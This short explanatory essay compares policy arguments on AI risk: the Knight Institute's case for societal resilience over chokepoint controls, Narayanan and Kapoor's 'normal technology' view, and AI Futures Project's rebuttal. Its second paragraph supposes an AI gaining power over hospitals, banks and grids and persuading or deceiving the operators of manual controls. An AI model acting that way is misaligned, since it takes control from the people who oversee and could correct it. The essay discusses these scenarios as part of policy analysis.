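The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Resilience also does less harm if the danger turns out to be small. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), also published by the institute, argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI proved to be a technology like electricity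 or the internet.

Resilience should help most against an AI that gains power slowly, because every independent hospital, bank and power grid is another system it has to control. Resilience may help very little against an AI far ahead of everyone else. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. If that is right, manual controls at a power station won't help much when the AI can persuade or deceive the people who operate them.

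Kapoor and colleagues plan to gather evidence on this by regularly testing whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. If the agents start to succeed, governments will have a stronger reason to consider more expensive precautions, and their earlier spending on hospitals and power grids will still have been useful.
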